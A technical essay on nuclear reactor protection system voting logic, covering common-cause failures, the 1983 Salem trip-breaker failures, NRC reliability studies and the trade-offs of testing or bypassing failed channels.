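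The difference between local and global coincidence grows with the number of monitored quantities. The American patent *Power supply with nuclear reactor* describes a system that monitors 18 or more quantities, each with its own set of four sensors. With 18 quantities and the table's values, local coincidence gives 18 × 12*L*²*T*, or one spurious trip in about 500 years. Under global coincidence each channel gives 18*L* false signals a year, and the formula squares that rate, so the result is 324 × 12*L*²*T*, or one spurious trip in about 28 years. A fleet of 90 reactors would have about three spurious trips a year under global coincidence and one every five or six years under local coincidence.

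Global coincidence is slightly better at detecting a danger that disturbs two quantities at once. If pressure and level both pass their setpoints, the red channel's pressure signal can combine with the blue channel's level signal to trip the reactor. The probability that the system misses both is 4*q*⁶ under global coincidence and 16*q*⁶ under local. Both are far below one in a billion, so the improvement does not justify the extra spurious trips. The patent's system and the Westinghouse design in the NRC manual both use local coincidence.

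The four channels do not always measure the same thing. In the boiling-water reactors planned for South Texas, each channel monitors the isolation valves on a different one of the four main steam lines, according to the STP safety report. The 2oo4 rule therefore also means that at least two lines have to close before this vote trips the reactor. If exactly two lines closed, both of their channels would have to work, because the other two channels monitor lines that are still open.

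Voting also does not prevent trips caused by signals that are true but unnecessary, such as the low-level signals after a feedwater pump stops, because all four channels agree. Lundteigen and Rausand make the same point about fire detectors that respond to a welder's flame. They add these "false demands" to the spurious rate as a separate term that does not depend on k or n. Voting therefore suppresses spurious trips but not most other false trips. This fits the record, since the American fleet has dozens of scrams a year, while the formulas predict far less than one spurious trip a year across the fleet from independent sensor faults.

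### From the vote to the breakers

The vote protects against bad sensors, but the equipment after it can also cause a spurious trip. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the total spurious rate by adding the rates of the sensors, the logic and the final devices. In a Westinghouse plant, the final devices are two trip breakers in a 1oo2 arrangement, so opening either one drops the rods. If each breaker opened falsely once a century, the pair would cause 0.02 spurious trips a year, ten times the rate from 18 sets of four sensors under local coincidence.

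Another arrangement, "one out of two taken twice", avoids this. The Union of Concerned Scientists guide describes it for the low-water signal in an American reactor, where two of the four level sensors belong to side A and two to side B. The reactor trips when at least one sensor on each side signals, so two sensors on the same side cannot trip it by themselves.

Four of the six possible pairs can complete the vote, so the spurious rate is 8*L*²*T*, a third lower than under 2oo4. But the system fails if both sensors on either side are dead, which has probability 2*q*², or 1 in 5,000 with the table's value of *q*. That is 50 times the failure probability of a full 2oo4 vote. The wiring is simpler than for 2oo4, because neither side needs to compare all four channels.

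Designers can connect breakers in the same pattern. Two parallel lines feed the rod drives, and each line has two breakers in series. The rods drop when at least one breaker opens in each line, so one breaker can open by mistake or for a test without shutting the plant down. But if both breakers in one line stick closed, the rods keep their power.

The patented design removes that weakness by using eight breakers, two controlled by each of the four channels. They are connected so that opening any two channels' breakers cuts the power and trips the reactor. The breakers themselves therefore carry out a 2oo4 vote.

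### Designs in use and on offer

CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, have two complete shutdown systems, each with 2oo3 voting. One drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. If the two systems were fully independent, the table's numbers would give a probability of 3*q*² × 3*q*², or 9 in 100 million, that both fail. Compared with four channels in one 2oo4 group, these six channels would have the same spurious trip rate, 2 × 6*L*²*T*, and a failure probability about 40 times lower. The second system also covers cases in which the first one signals correctly but its rods do not drop.

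In *Validation of the ROVER-F Code for ROP Trip Probability Calculations*, Pitre and Laratta describe how CANDU designers set the trip for excess power. Power can rise in one part of the core while the average stays normal, so each channel has detectors spread through the core, and any one of them can trip its channel. Detectors in different places can therefore trip two channels. For each power pattern on a list, the setpoints must give at least a 98 per cent chance of a trip before any of the fuel gets too hot to cool properly.

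For this calculation, the designers assume that the most effective of the three channels is out of service and that the other two must both trip, so a 2oo3 system has to meet the target as a 2oo2 system. The remaining 2 per cent comes from uncertainty in the measurements and the fuel power, not from broken equipment. Some of that uncertainty affects all the detectors alike, so multiplying 2 per cent by 2 per cent would overstate the benefit of having two systems.

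The South Texas design uses two rounds of voting. Each of four sensor channels sends its result for each quantity to all four divisions of trip logic, and each division takes its own 2oo4 vote. A second 2oo4 vote among the divisions then decides whether the reactor scrams. The second vote prevents one faulty logic unit from shutting down the plant, which a single faulty train can do in a Westinghouse plant.

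During startup, the same design drops the voting requirement for its neutron monitors, so a trip signal from any single division scrams the reactor unless the operators have switched this rule off. The rule turns off automatically once the plant is in its normal running mode. A spurious trip during startup loses the owner less money because the reactor has little or no electricity to sell, and one-out-of-four (1oo4) voting misses a real danger only if all four channels fail.

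GE Hitachi's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA)* (2025) covers a newer small boiling-water reactor with a primary protection system and a separate "diverse" one. Like CANDU, the reactor has a second system instead of relying only on more channels in the first. Its passive cooling also needs fewer automatic actions, so fewer functions could operate by mistake.

South Korean engineers kept four channels and moved the vote into software. In *Digital System Reliability Test for the Evaluation of Safety Critical Software*, Shin, Nam and colleagues describe a prototype in which each channel makes its own 2oo4 comparison, or 2oo3 when staff bypass a channel. The researchers calculated a failure probability of 4.5 in 10,000 for one channel and 3.6 in 10 million for the four-channel system. The patent's target for the whole system was almost the same, at 3.4 in 10 million.

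With Shin and colleagues' figure of 4.5 in 10,000, the formula gives 4 × (4.5 in 10,000)³, or about 3.6 in 10 billion, a thousand times lower than their result for the system. Their model covers the whole system, from the sensors to the trip breakers, so either some part of it must have less redundancy than the formula assumes, or they allowed for some shared faults.

They also tested a single channel with 7,000 sets of simulated readings, found no errors, and concluded that the calculated figure for the whole system can be met. But by their own method, 7,000 error-free tests give only 50 per cent confidence that a channel's software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing a failure rate of 3.6 in 10 million directly, at the same confidence, would take about 1.9 million tests. The figure for the whole system therefore depends on the calculation and on how independent the four channels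 are.

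## Why faults shared between channels limit what voting can do

The formulas for 2oo4 voting assume that the four channels fail independently. In a real plant, one manufacturer usually supplies all four and the same technicians calibrate them, so a bad batch of parts or a wrong instruction can disable or falsely trigger several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a software maker, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance among the typical causes.

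### The beta factor

The simplest way to include shared faults is the beta factor, β, the share of channel failures that strike all the channels together. If a channel is dead with probability *q*, all four are dead together with probability β*q*, and each also fails separately with probability (1 − β)*q*. False signals, which a channel gives *L* times a year, divide in the same way. For 2oo4, where *T* is how long a false signal lasts:

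failure to trip ≈ β*q* + 4[(1 − β)*q*]³

spurious trips per year ≈ β*L* + 12[(1 − β)*L*]²*T*

With the earlier values (*q* = 0.01, *L* = 0.1 a year, *T* = 8 hours) and a β of 5 per cent, shared faults add 5 in 10,000 to the probability of a failure to trip, while independent faults add about 3 in a million. Shared faults also add 0.005 spurious trips a year, compared with 0.0001 from independent faults. The table gives the totals, assuming as before that a false trip costs $2 million, a missed trip costs $10 billion and there is one demand a year.

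| Rule | Failure to trip, per demand | Spurious trips, per year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| 1oo2 | 6 in 10,000 | 1 in 5 | $6 million |
| 2oo2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 | $195 million |
| 2oo3 | 8 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | $8 million |
| 2oo4 | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | $5 million |

2oo4 is still the best rule once shared faults are included, but its expected cost rises from $40,000 to $5 million a year. Its advantage over a single channel falls from a factor of 2,500 to about 20 for missed dangers, and from 900 to about 20 for spurious trips. No number of identical channels can do better than that, because the shared part of the failure probability, β*q*, stays the same however many there are. A fifth channel would remove most of the 3 in a million that comes from independent failures, but leave the 5 in 10,000 that comes from shared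 ones.

The result does not depend much on the choice of 5 per cent. With these values, β would have to fall below about 0.04 per cent before independent faults caused most of the failures to trip.

The beta factor is crude, though. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, another software guide, explains that it assumes a common cause always disables every component in the group. Real shared faults often affect only some of them. American risk analysts therefore use alpha factors, where α*ₖ* is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* of the components fail. The difference matters for 2oo4 because a fault that disables exactly two channels leaves the other two able to trip the reactor, while a fault that makes exactly two channels signal falsely causes a trip.

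β also depends on the kind of fault. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimated alpha factors by cause for equipment across American plants. Before adding data on particular components, they found alpha factors two to three times higher for environmental causes, such as heat or debris, than for failures in general.

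### Salem, February 1983

In the Salem failures, the second trip breaker added little protection because both breakers had the same worn part and had been poorly maintained in the same way.

There were warnings at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2, where a breaker failed to open in a test on 20 August 1982. On 6 January 1983 a breaker failed again, this time when a low water level in a steam generator called for a real trip. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), the NRC staff's review, reports that the plant blamed dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage device that should have opened the breaker. Workers then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted that device and the ones on Unit 1, with a Westinghouse representative supervising. The breakers worked on 20 February.

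On 22 February, Unit 1 was starting up at 20 per cent power when it lost an electrical supply and the water level in its steam generators dropped. The protection system signalled for a trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. They responded well, but their action hid the failure because everyone took the shutdown for an ordinary manual trip, and the plant restarted.

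Three days later, at 12 per cent power, the same signal came and both breakers again stayed closed. This time the manual trip took 25 seconds. The staff discovered the earlier failure only on 26 February, when they went back over the computer printout from the 22nd after questions from NRC inspectors.

Dircks found that a lack of lubrication had sped up the wear. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them, and the work orders for the January cleaning classed the breakers as unrelated to safety, which exempted the job from quality review. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* adds that workers used an unapproved lubricant in January, which may have made the breakers stick. Dircks also lists more frequent operation than the designers intended as a possible contributor. If so, every false trip and every test brought the breakers slightly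 closer to failing.

The manual trip worked because the switch also energised a second coil in each breaker, the shunt trip, which was not yet connected to the automatic signal. The plant's safety analysis had not relied on the shunt trip.

*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later NRC risk analysis, puts the normal probability that one breaker fails at 1.5 in 1,000. If the breakers were independent, both would fail about twice in a million demands. The analysis instead assumes that once one breaker has failed, the other fails 19 per cent of the time, so both fail 2.8 times in 10,000 demands. Given that both breakers failed, it estimates the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each of the two events, roughly a thousand times the risk of an ordinary scram. This assumes operators fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. The core damage estimate is probably too high for Salem because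 the NRC's model was not adjusted for a reactor at such low power.

Before breakers stuck at Salem, other plants had reported similar failures of one breaker in a pair, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, the report that concluded the NRC's follow-up. The NRC's *Issue 75* links the Salem failures to problems that the agency had described to plants in two earlier bulletins and a circular. When one breaker fails alone, the other still opens and no harm results, so the failure is easy to treat as only a repair job. But it is also the best available evidence that the second breaker may be about to fail in the same way.

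After Salem, the NRC required Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip. Every plant had to analyse each unplanned shutdown before restarting. Each plant also had to test its different trip devices separately, because a test of both together would pass even if one had failed.

### What the plant records show

The NRC later paid for a study of each American manufacturer's protection system, in a series numbered NUREG/CR-5500. The Westinghouse study, described earlier, is *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System Unavailability, 1984–1995* (Eide, Calley and colleagues, 1999). At least two engineers reviewed each of its 15,000 records, and only about 1,000 described a real failure of a relevant component. A record counted as a fraction of a failure if it did not make clear whether a part had failed completely or whether the failure affected safety.

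The table adds results from the General Electric study by Eide and colleagues and from the NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*. The failure figures are per million demands.

| System | Records, period | Failures, automatic trip only | Failures, with operators' manual trip | Share from common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
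| Westinghouse | 15,000, 1984–1995 | 20–22 | 4.5–5.4 | about 95% |
| General Electric | 7,000, 1984–1995 | 5.8 | 2.6 | over 99.9% |
| Combustion Engineering | 2,400, 1984–1998 | 6.5–7.5 | 1.6–5.7 | about 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee | 600 for both types, 1984–1998 | 0.78 | 0.009 | over 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | (as above) | 1.6 | 0.84 | over 99% |

The Westinghouse study left out spurious trips, along with every component failure that did not affect automatic shutdown, and the results for the other makers are also probabilities of a failure to trip. So no comparable evidence supports the 0.005 spurious trips a year calculated above. β could easily be higher for false signals than for missed ones, because in a de-energise-to-trip system a shared loss of power causes a trip.

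In the Westinghouse system, the channels that vote 2oo4 account for only 24 per cent of the failure probability, and the two logic trains after the vote account for 63 per cent. Each train has a single circuit board, the undervoltage driver card, that cuts the current to the breaker's coil. If both cards fail, the vote has no effect, and this combination contributes 46 per cent of the total. Operators can bypass the cards with the manual switch, which is the main reason manual trips reduce the Westinghouse figure by about three-quarters. The breakers contribute only about 7 per cent, which Eide and colleagues attribute to the automatic shunt trip and better maintenance since Salem.

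The calculation behind the 46 per cent includes no event in which both driver cards failed. In 1989 maintenance work damaged both cards in a reactor that was shut down, but the analysts excluded this event because staff found the damage before the plant returned to power. The estimated chance that both cards fail, 1 in 100,000, comes from two failures of single cards in 7,424 demands, multiplied by about 3 per cent for the chance that the other card fails too. The 3 per cent comes from shared faults in other Westinghouse components. The analysts warn that their starting assumptions in this step can change the results significantly. They also found very few events of any kind in which a common cause had completely disabled a whole group of components.

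The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but shared faults still dominate. A Westinghouse module that processes the pressure signal fails about 1.6 times in 10,000 demands. If failures were independent, three or more of the four modules would fail together about 1.6 times in 100 billion demands. The study's estimate with shared faults is 4.5 in a million, some 270,000 times higher. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the true figure would still be about 270 times the independent one.

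Better components widen the gap between shared and independent failures. The ratio of the two is roughly β/(4*q*²), so if each channel's failure probability *q* falls tenfold, the ratio rises a hundredfold.

General Electric's boiling-water reactors have a different weak point, the small electrically operated valves that start the rods moving. Water pressure pushes the rods up into the core. The valves and their backups contribute 29 per cent of the failure probability. In 1984 an unsuitable seat material affected all the main valves in a single event. The study suggests that testing a tenth of the rods every four months helped plants find such problems before they became catastrophic. A manual trip depends on the same valves, so it reduces the failure probability by only about 55 per cent.

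In 1980, before the study period, 76 of the 185 rods at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama failed to insert. The tank that receives water from the rod drives during a scram had not drained properly. If that tank is already full, the water has nowhere to go and the rods cannot move, however well the sensors and logic work.

Across all four makers, about 80 per cent of the common-cause events came from ordinary wear or from parts drifting out of specification. Design and manufacturing errors caused 7 per cent and human errors 6 per cent. Most of the events involved degraded parts that still worked to some extent, and plants usually found them by testing or on routine tours. This is fairly favourable for 2oo4, because staff have time to notice parts that wear out gradually. Staff at Salem also had time, but they repaired the first breaker without working out why it had failed.

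The Babcock & Wilcox results also change the earlier comparison between the risk from failures to trip and the risk from spurious trips. The NRC's figure of 1.6 in a million for Davis-Besse is nearly 180 times the one that Enzinna and colleagues used. In the same calculation, it gives a yearly risk of 3.2 in 10 million from failures to trip, which is about three times the risk from spurious trips. The earlier figure gave one-sixtieth. Across the NRC's 90 per cent range, the risk from failures to trip runs from half the spurious-trip risk to nine times as much. At Oconee the old and new estimates nearly agree.

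### Diversity and its price

The usual remedy for shared faults is diversity, which means doing the same job with different measurements, devices or software so that one cause is unlikely to defeat them all.

The most common form of diversity is to measure different quantities. According to Eide, Calley and colleagues, most disturbances in a Westinghouse plant would set off at least three different trip signals. They modelled two, one based on pressure and one on the temperature rise across the core. If the two sets of processing modules had nothing in common, both would fail in about 2.5 of every 10 billion demands. The study's estimate is 1.8 in every million, because the modules are similar enough to share faults even though they process different quantities.

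Diverse devices can also share a part. The undervoltage coil fails to open a Westinghouse breaker about 2.5 times in 10,000 demands, and the shunt trip about 5.8 times in 10,000. Both would fail independently on the same demand about 1.5 times in 10 million. But both have to move the same mechanism, which the study estimates will jam 370 times in 10 million demands, so adding a third kind of coil would barely reduce the chance that the breaker fails to open.

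Oconee avoids this problem because its breakers drop one group of rods and a separate electronic trip cuts the power to another. Davis-Besse also has two ways of tripping, but each acts on all the rods, so a shared fault in the rods can defeat both. When operators can also trip the reactor by hand, Oconee's estimated failure probability is about a hundred times lower than Davis-Besse's.

Diverse software matters because identical programs contain identical errors. If all four channels run the same code and it mishandles some unusual combination of readings, they will all produce the same wrong output, and the voting logic will act on it.

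Diversity makes false trips more frequent. Suppose a plant adds a second protection system, with four channels of a different design, and either system can trip the reactor. With the values used above and no faults in common, the probability that both fail is (5 in 10,000)², or 2.5 in 10 million. Spurious trips double, from 0.005 to 0.01 a year. At $2 million each, the extra trips cost $10,000 a year, while the expected cost of missed dangers falls by about $5 million.

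A cheaper option is to keep four channels and make two of them a different type. If a shared fault disables one pair, the other pair can still complete the vote, so the failure probability falls from 5 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100,000. But a shared fault that makes either pair signal falsely trips the reactor, and with two pairs this happens twice as often. Using four different types would avoid the increase, but the plant would have to buy, calibrate and keep spares for four designs.

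This arithmetic understates the drawbacks of diversity because it counts only faulty instruments. Each new measured quantity can also reach its setpoint when no trip is needed, and voting does not stop the resulting trip because the instruments are reading correctly. Designers can set the backup's setpoint further from normal operation than the main one, which avoids most of these trips but makes the backup slower to act in a real emergency. The extra equipment also needs more tests, which gives technicians more chances to make a mistake.

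### Digital equipment since 1998

Most of the evidence above comes from older electronics. Combustion Engineering plants allowed an early comparison with digital equipment, because some calculated the margin to fuel damage with digital computers and others with analogue ones. The NRC's study found that this choice made no difference to the estimated failure probability, which depends mainly on the relays and breakers further along the trip path.

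*Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (Eide, 2016) covers digital parts of Westinghouse protection systems from 1998 to 2015. Twelve plants used Eagle-21, a computerised system for processing the channels' signals, and reported no common-cause failure of its digital parts in about 196 reactor-years. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if such failures occurred on average once every 65 reactor-years, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. The solid-state logic used in about 45 plants had one common-cause failure, a test error that disabled both trains of a pressure-protection function and was noticed immediately by staff.

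In one near miss, a technician checked the setpoint of a water-level channel with the wrong calibration instrument. The setpoint appeared to be out of adjustment, so the technician reset it. When the second channel also seemed to be out, the staff became suspicious and checked the instrument. If they had carried on, all three channels would have gone back into service with wrong setpoints, and voting would not have revealed the error because the channels would have agreed with one another.

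Eide also lists shared faults that could have caused false trips. In several cases, thin metal growths called whiskers short-circuited one logic board and had begun to form on others. In another, electrical noise made two different cards send false signals for a reactor trip and for emergency cooling. His failure rates cover only faults that stop the system from acting, and he leaves the rate of false signals for later work.

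Common-cause failures in equipment of all kinds have become much rarer across American plants. Ma and colleagues count 32.8 a year between 1997 and 2001, and 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Complete failures of a whole group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. β may not have fallen, because it is a ratio and single failures may have become rarer too. The decline also leaves analysts with less data for estimating β, and Ma and colleagues expect to need new methods.

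The estimates do not exist yet for digital systems. In the 2024 fiscal year the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out whether plant records could support them, and Ma and colleagues describe that work as unfinished. They distinguish two problems that engineers often treat as one. The first is the same fault in redundant copies of a digital system, such as identical software in several trains, which β is meant to describe. The second is a single digital failure that affects many pieces of equipment with different jobs. They argue that no β can represent this second problem, and that analysts have to trace each connection in the plant model.

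## Testing or repairing a channel while the reactor runs

A failed channel can appear to work for months, so plants test their channels regularly, mostly while the reactor is running. A channel cannot vote normally during a test or repair, and the staff can either bypass it or place it in trip. Bypassing it leaves the other three channels to vote 2oo3. Placing it in trip fixes its output in the tripped state. This supplies one of the two required signals, so a signal from any of the other three channels shuts the reactor down (1oo3).

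The table uses the earlier values (*q* = 0.01, *L* = 0.1 a year, *T* = 8 hours) and leaves out shared faults. The yearly rates are for a plant that stays in the same state all year.

| Channels out of service | Vote of the rest | Failure to trip, per demand | Spurious trips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2oo4 | 4 in a million | 11 in 100,000 |
| One bypassed | 2oo3 | 3 in 10,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
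| One in trip | 1oo3 | 1 in a million | 0.3 |
| One bypassed, one in trip | 1oo2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| Two bypassed | 2oo2 | 1 in 50 | 2 in 100,000 |

The earlier costs were $2 million for a spurious trip and $10 billion for a missed one. If there is one demand a year, running for a year with one channel in bypass has an expected cost of $3 million, nearly all from missed trips. Running for a year with the channel in trip has an expected cost of about $610,000, nearly all from spurious trips. On these numbers, the staff should place the channel in trip.

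The comparison favours bypass if the channels are more reliable, with *q* below about 1 in 220, because the bypassed system fails with probability 3*q*². Eide and colleagues put the failure probability of one Westinghouse pressure module at 1.6 in 10,000. A whole channel ten times as likely to fail as that module would still be reliable enough to favour bypass.

Shared faults have the opposite effect. A fault that disables all three remaining channels defeats both arrangements, but one that disables exactly two defeats only the 2oo3 vote.

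Bypassing two channels is much worse than bypassing one, because a single dead channel then blocks the trip. Babcock & Wilcox plants have an interlock that prevents staff from bypassing a second channel while the first is in bypass. If a second channel fails, the staff have to put one of the two in trip and the other in bypass, which leaves a 1oo2 vote. Andrachek, Andre and colleagues (2011) argued in *Justification for a Technical Specification Action* for a permitted course of action at Westinghouse plants with two failed channels. Nothing stops a technician from putting two channels in trip at once, but that mistake shuts the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected.

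### The owners' case for indefinite bypass

In 1988 the NRC agreed that Babcock & Wilcox plants could test each instrument channel every six months instead of every month, provided they kept a failed channel in bypass for no more than 48 hours and then placed it in trip. Engineers call this limit the allowed outage time. Several of the plants had licences that set no limit, and their owners wanted to keep it that way.

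The NRC gave two reasons, which Enzinna and colleagues quote in their 1989 report for the owners. The first was that the system had "never been reviewed as a three channel system", which it becomes if one channel stays in bypass permanently. The second was that 48 hours would give a plant enough time for "virtually all repairs", which the NRC judged from information supplied by Combustion Engineering.

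The owners answered that they had a four-channel system with a bypass, not a three-channel one, and that the NRC had accepted the bypass when it reviewed the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 1973. But the plant had told the NRC that the bypass was for testing and maintenance, so the approval did not clearly cover operating for months with a channel bypassed. The NRC's first reason also has some merit, because a review of a three-channel system would have to check for cases like the stuck water-level sensor, where one fault both creates the danger and disables a channel.

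Courtney Smyth, who chaired the owners' committee on operating rules, wrote in the covering letter that no plant was asking to use the longer test interval until the NRC had ruled on the appeal. By the owners' own figures, waiting meant accepting about 0.21 spurious trips per reactor per year that the longer interval would have avoided.

Both sides agreed about the first 48 hours, which is enough time for most repairs. They disagreed about parts that technicians cannot reach or replace during operation, mainly sensors attached to the pressurised cooling circuit. In the owners' survey, the three Oconee reactors reported several temperature sensors that could not be fixed until the next refuelling. Arkansas Nuclear One reported four failures between 1980 and 1985 that required someone to enter the reactor building. Two other plants had no data.

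Enzinna and colleagues first studied failures to trip. They took fault models the NRC had already reviewed, assumed that one channel had failed, and ran each model with that channel in bypass and then in trip. At Oconee the choice made no difference, because breaker failures dominated the result. At Davis-Besse, bypass made a failure to trip about three times as likely, but the probability was still only 3 in 100 million. These plants use global coincidence, which gives the remaining channels more ways to complete the vote.

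Industry records gave 0.50 test-induced spurious trips a year, or about one in every 208 tests, for a plant that tested one instrument channel and one set of trip logic and breakers each week. If each instrument channel is instead tested every six months, staff test one of them only about once every six weeks. The rate then falls to 0.29 trips a year, assuming that trips rise in proportion to the number of times people handle the equipment.

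Leaving a failed channel in trip cancels this gain. The weekly breaker test puts its own trip signal into the logic, so a second signal from the failed channel would shut the reactor down. Technicians therefore have to switch the failed channel from trip to bypass before each breaker test and back to trip afterwards. They are then handling the instrument channels every week again, and the rate returns to 0.50.

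The owners then added the lone signals that a 2oo4 or 2oo3 vote would ignore. The survey had found 0.23 of these per reactor per year, and each would trip a reactor that already had one channel in trip. To compare the two kinds of risk, Enzinna and colleagues used the same factors as for a plant with all four channels working: 3.7 in 10 million per spurious trip and 0.2 a year for failures to trip.

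| | All four working | One bypassed | One in trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to trip per demand, Davis-Besse | 9 in a billion | 30 in a billion | 9 in a billion |
| Failure to trip per demand, Oconee | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Spurious trips per year from tests | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Spurious trips per year from lone signals | none | none | 0.23 |
| Core melt risk per year, Davis-Besse | 1.1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million | 2.7 in 10 million |
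| Core melt risk per year, Oconee | 3.1 in 10 million | 3.1 in 10 million | 4.7 in 10 million |

The owners concluded that forcing a plant to trip its failed channel would make it less safe.

### Testing the owners' argument

The figure of 0.23 lone signals a year is slightly too high because it counts all four channels, and only three can still add a signal when the fourth is already in trip. It should be about 0.17, which lowers the total from 0.73 to 0.67 but does not change the ranking.

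The larger uncertainty is how much bypass raises the probability of a failure to trip. Placing the channel in trip adds 0.44 spurious trips a year, which raises core melt risk by 1.6 in 10 million. Dividing that by 0.2 gives a break-even point of about 8 in 10 million, so bypass is safer unless it adds more than that to the probability of failure per demand. The owners' figure for Davis-Besse was 2 in 100 million, well below the break-even point.

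That margin depends on the estimate of 9 failures in a billion demands with all four channels working, but the NRC's later study estimated 1.6 in a million. With the NRC's figure, bypass would be the less safe choice if it raised the probability of failure by more than half, and in the owners' model it more than tripled it. The increase may be smaller under the NRC's estimate, because shared faults make up nearly all of that figure and many of them would defeat the system whether or not a channel was bypassed. So the argument holds up well at Oconee, where the breakers dominate, but it is unproven at Davis-Besse. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report* on the four manufacturers' reliability studies warned that such estimates "must be used with caution", because the systems fail so rarely that there is little experience to support the estimates.

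The owners also had a financial interest. An extra 0.44 trips a year costs at least $880,000 in lost sales, while the extra core melt risk, at $10 billion per accident, has an expected cost of about $1,600. If a sensor failed nine months before refuelling, placing its channel in trip would cost the owner about $660,000. Enzinna and colleagues argue only from safety and do not estimate the cost of a trip. Reducing trips was already a priority for the group, which had studied 186 of them over five years, according to an earlier letter to the NRC.

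None of this makes the owners wrong, since the safety and financial arguments support the same choice here. But a modest change in one assumption could reverse the small safety difference, though not the financial one.

The NRC eventually relented, and under its standard rules for these plants, in *RPS Instrumentation* (2004), staff have one hour to put a failed channel in bypass or in trip, where it can stay indefinitely. The rules cite the NRC's evaluation of the 1989 report as their basis. They apply to whole channels, so one broken temperature sensor also takes that channel's working pressure sensor out of normal voting.

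Plants with other designs have stricter limits. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Instrumentation*, for a boiling-water reactor, gives staff 12 hours to place a failed channel, or the side of the logic it belongs to, in trip. The difference probably comes from the "one out of two taken twice" logic that many of these reactors use. Bypassing one sensor leaves its side with only one other sensor, and if that one has failed too, the reactor cannot trip. Placing the failed sensor in trip keeps its side tripped, so either sensor on the other side can then trip the reactor.

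How staff handle a failed channel also depends on the consequences of a false actuation. At Salem, staff normally place a failed reactor trip channel in trip, according to nostem's *RPS/SSPS*, a set of study notes for plant operators. But they bypass a failed channel in the system that sprays water inside the containment building, to make accidental spraying less likely.

### How often to test

Testing less often leaves faults hidden for longer. The average probability that a channel is dead, λ*T*₁/2, grows in proportion to the interval *T*₁ between tests, and plant data support this. The NRC's *On-Line Testability of Protection Systems* gives relay failure probabilities of 7.2 in 10,000 with tests every six months and 22 in 10,000 with tests every 18 months, about three times as high. The effect on the whole system was much smaller. For about a fifth of the relays at the Oconee 3 reactor,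 the longer interval raised the estimated probability of a failure to trip by 14 per cent.

Testing more often also has drawbacks. After Salem, the NRC asked every plant to check its test intervals, allowing for operator errors and the loss of a channel during tests, and for wear from testing. The NRC then concluded that testing weekly instead of monthly would lower the probability of failure by less than a factor of four. It added that the extra stress could make shared faults more likely, and that tests cannot detect every fault.

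A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose that staff test the four channels at evenly spaced times, and that when they find one dead channel they check the others. A fault that disables all four then stays hidden for *T*₁/8 on average. With a chance *p* that a test trips the reactor, the expected yearly cost is:

(4/*T*₁) × *p* × C_false + βλ(*T*₁/8) × C_miss

As the interval grows, the first term falls and the second rises. With *p* = 1 in 208, β = 5 per cent, λ = 0.02 a year and the usual costs, the total is lowest at an interval of about 64 days. It would be about 30 per cent higher with monthly tests and about 60 per cent higher with six-monthly tests.

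This calculation counts every missed vote as a missed trip, although another measured quantity would usually trip the reactor. If other signals tripped the reactor in nine out of ten of these cases, the best interval would be nearly seven months. Six months is therefore reasonable for a plant with several independent ways to detect each danger, but too long otherwise.

In 1985 NRC staff noticed that some older plants could test parts of their protection systems only during shutdowns, about every 18 months. The agency considered requiring modifications at 42 plants, at about $300,000 each. It closed the issue in 1993 with no new requirements, reasoning that more testing at power could also raise the risk through human error and reduced redundancy during tests.

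### Testing in bypass at Westinghouse plants

Westinghouse plants traditionally placed a channel in trip to test it. If each test lasts four hours and a plant tests four channels a month, the reactor spends 192 hours a year in the 1oo3 state. The spurious trip rate in that state is 0.3 a year, so testing adds about 0.007 trips a year, excluding those caused by technicians' mistakes. That is about 60 times the rate from the normal 2oo4 vote.

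In February 1983, the month of the Salem failures, the Westinghouse owners asked the NRC to change this. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse RPS Surveillance Frequencies and Out-of-Service Times*, they proposed testing the channels quarterly instead of monthly and doing the routine tests in bypass. They also asked for six hours instead of one to put a failed channel into trip. If staff needed to test a second channel in the meantime, the failed one would stay in trip and the one under test would go into bypass.

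With the same four-hour tests, quarterly testing in bypass would put the reactor in the 2oo3 state for 64 hours a year. If *q* stayed the same, the average probability of a failure to trip from independent faults would rise from 4 to about 6 in a million. Shared faults already contribute 500 in a million, so the total would barely change.

The owners also estimated small changes in core melt risk. They expected the risk from failures to trip to rise by 5 in 100 million a year and the risk from unnecessary trips to fall by 7 in 100 million. The net gain of 2 in 100 million is far too small to verify. In February 1985 the NRC accepted the proposal with some limits and treated the risk as essentially unchanged. It justified the change by the labour saved, which it estimated at about one person's work per reactor per year, or $160 million across 61 reactors over their remaining lives. This justification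 is more candid than the one the Babcock & Wilcox owners offered, and it leaves out the value of the avoided trips.

The NRC staff later accepted further Westinghouse analyses of test intervals and bypass times, according to TSTF (2002), an industry proposal to change the standard rules. Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023) reports that many plants now test in bypass while some still test in trip. It is a sales sheet for bypass equipment, so the company benefits if more plants test in bypass.

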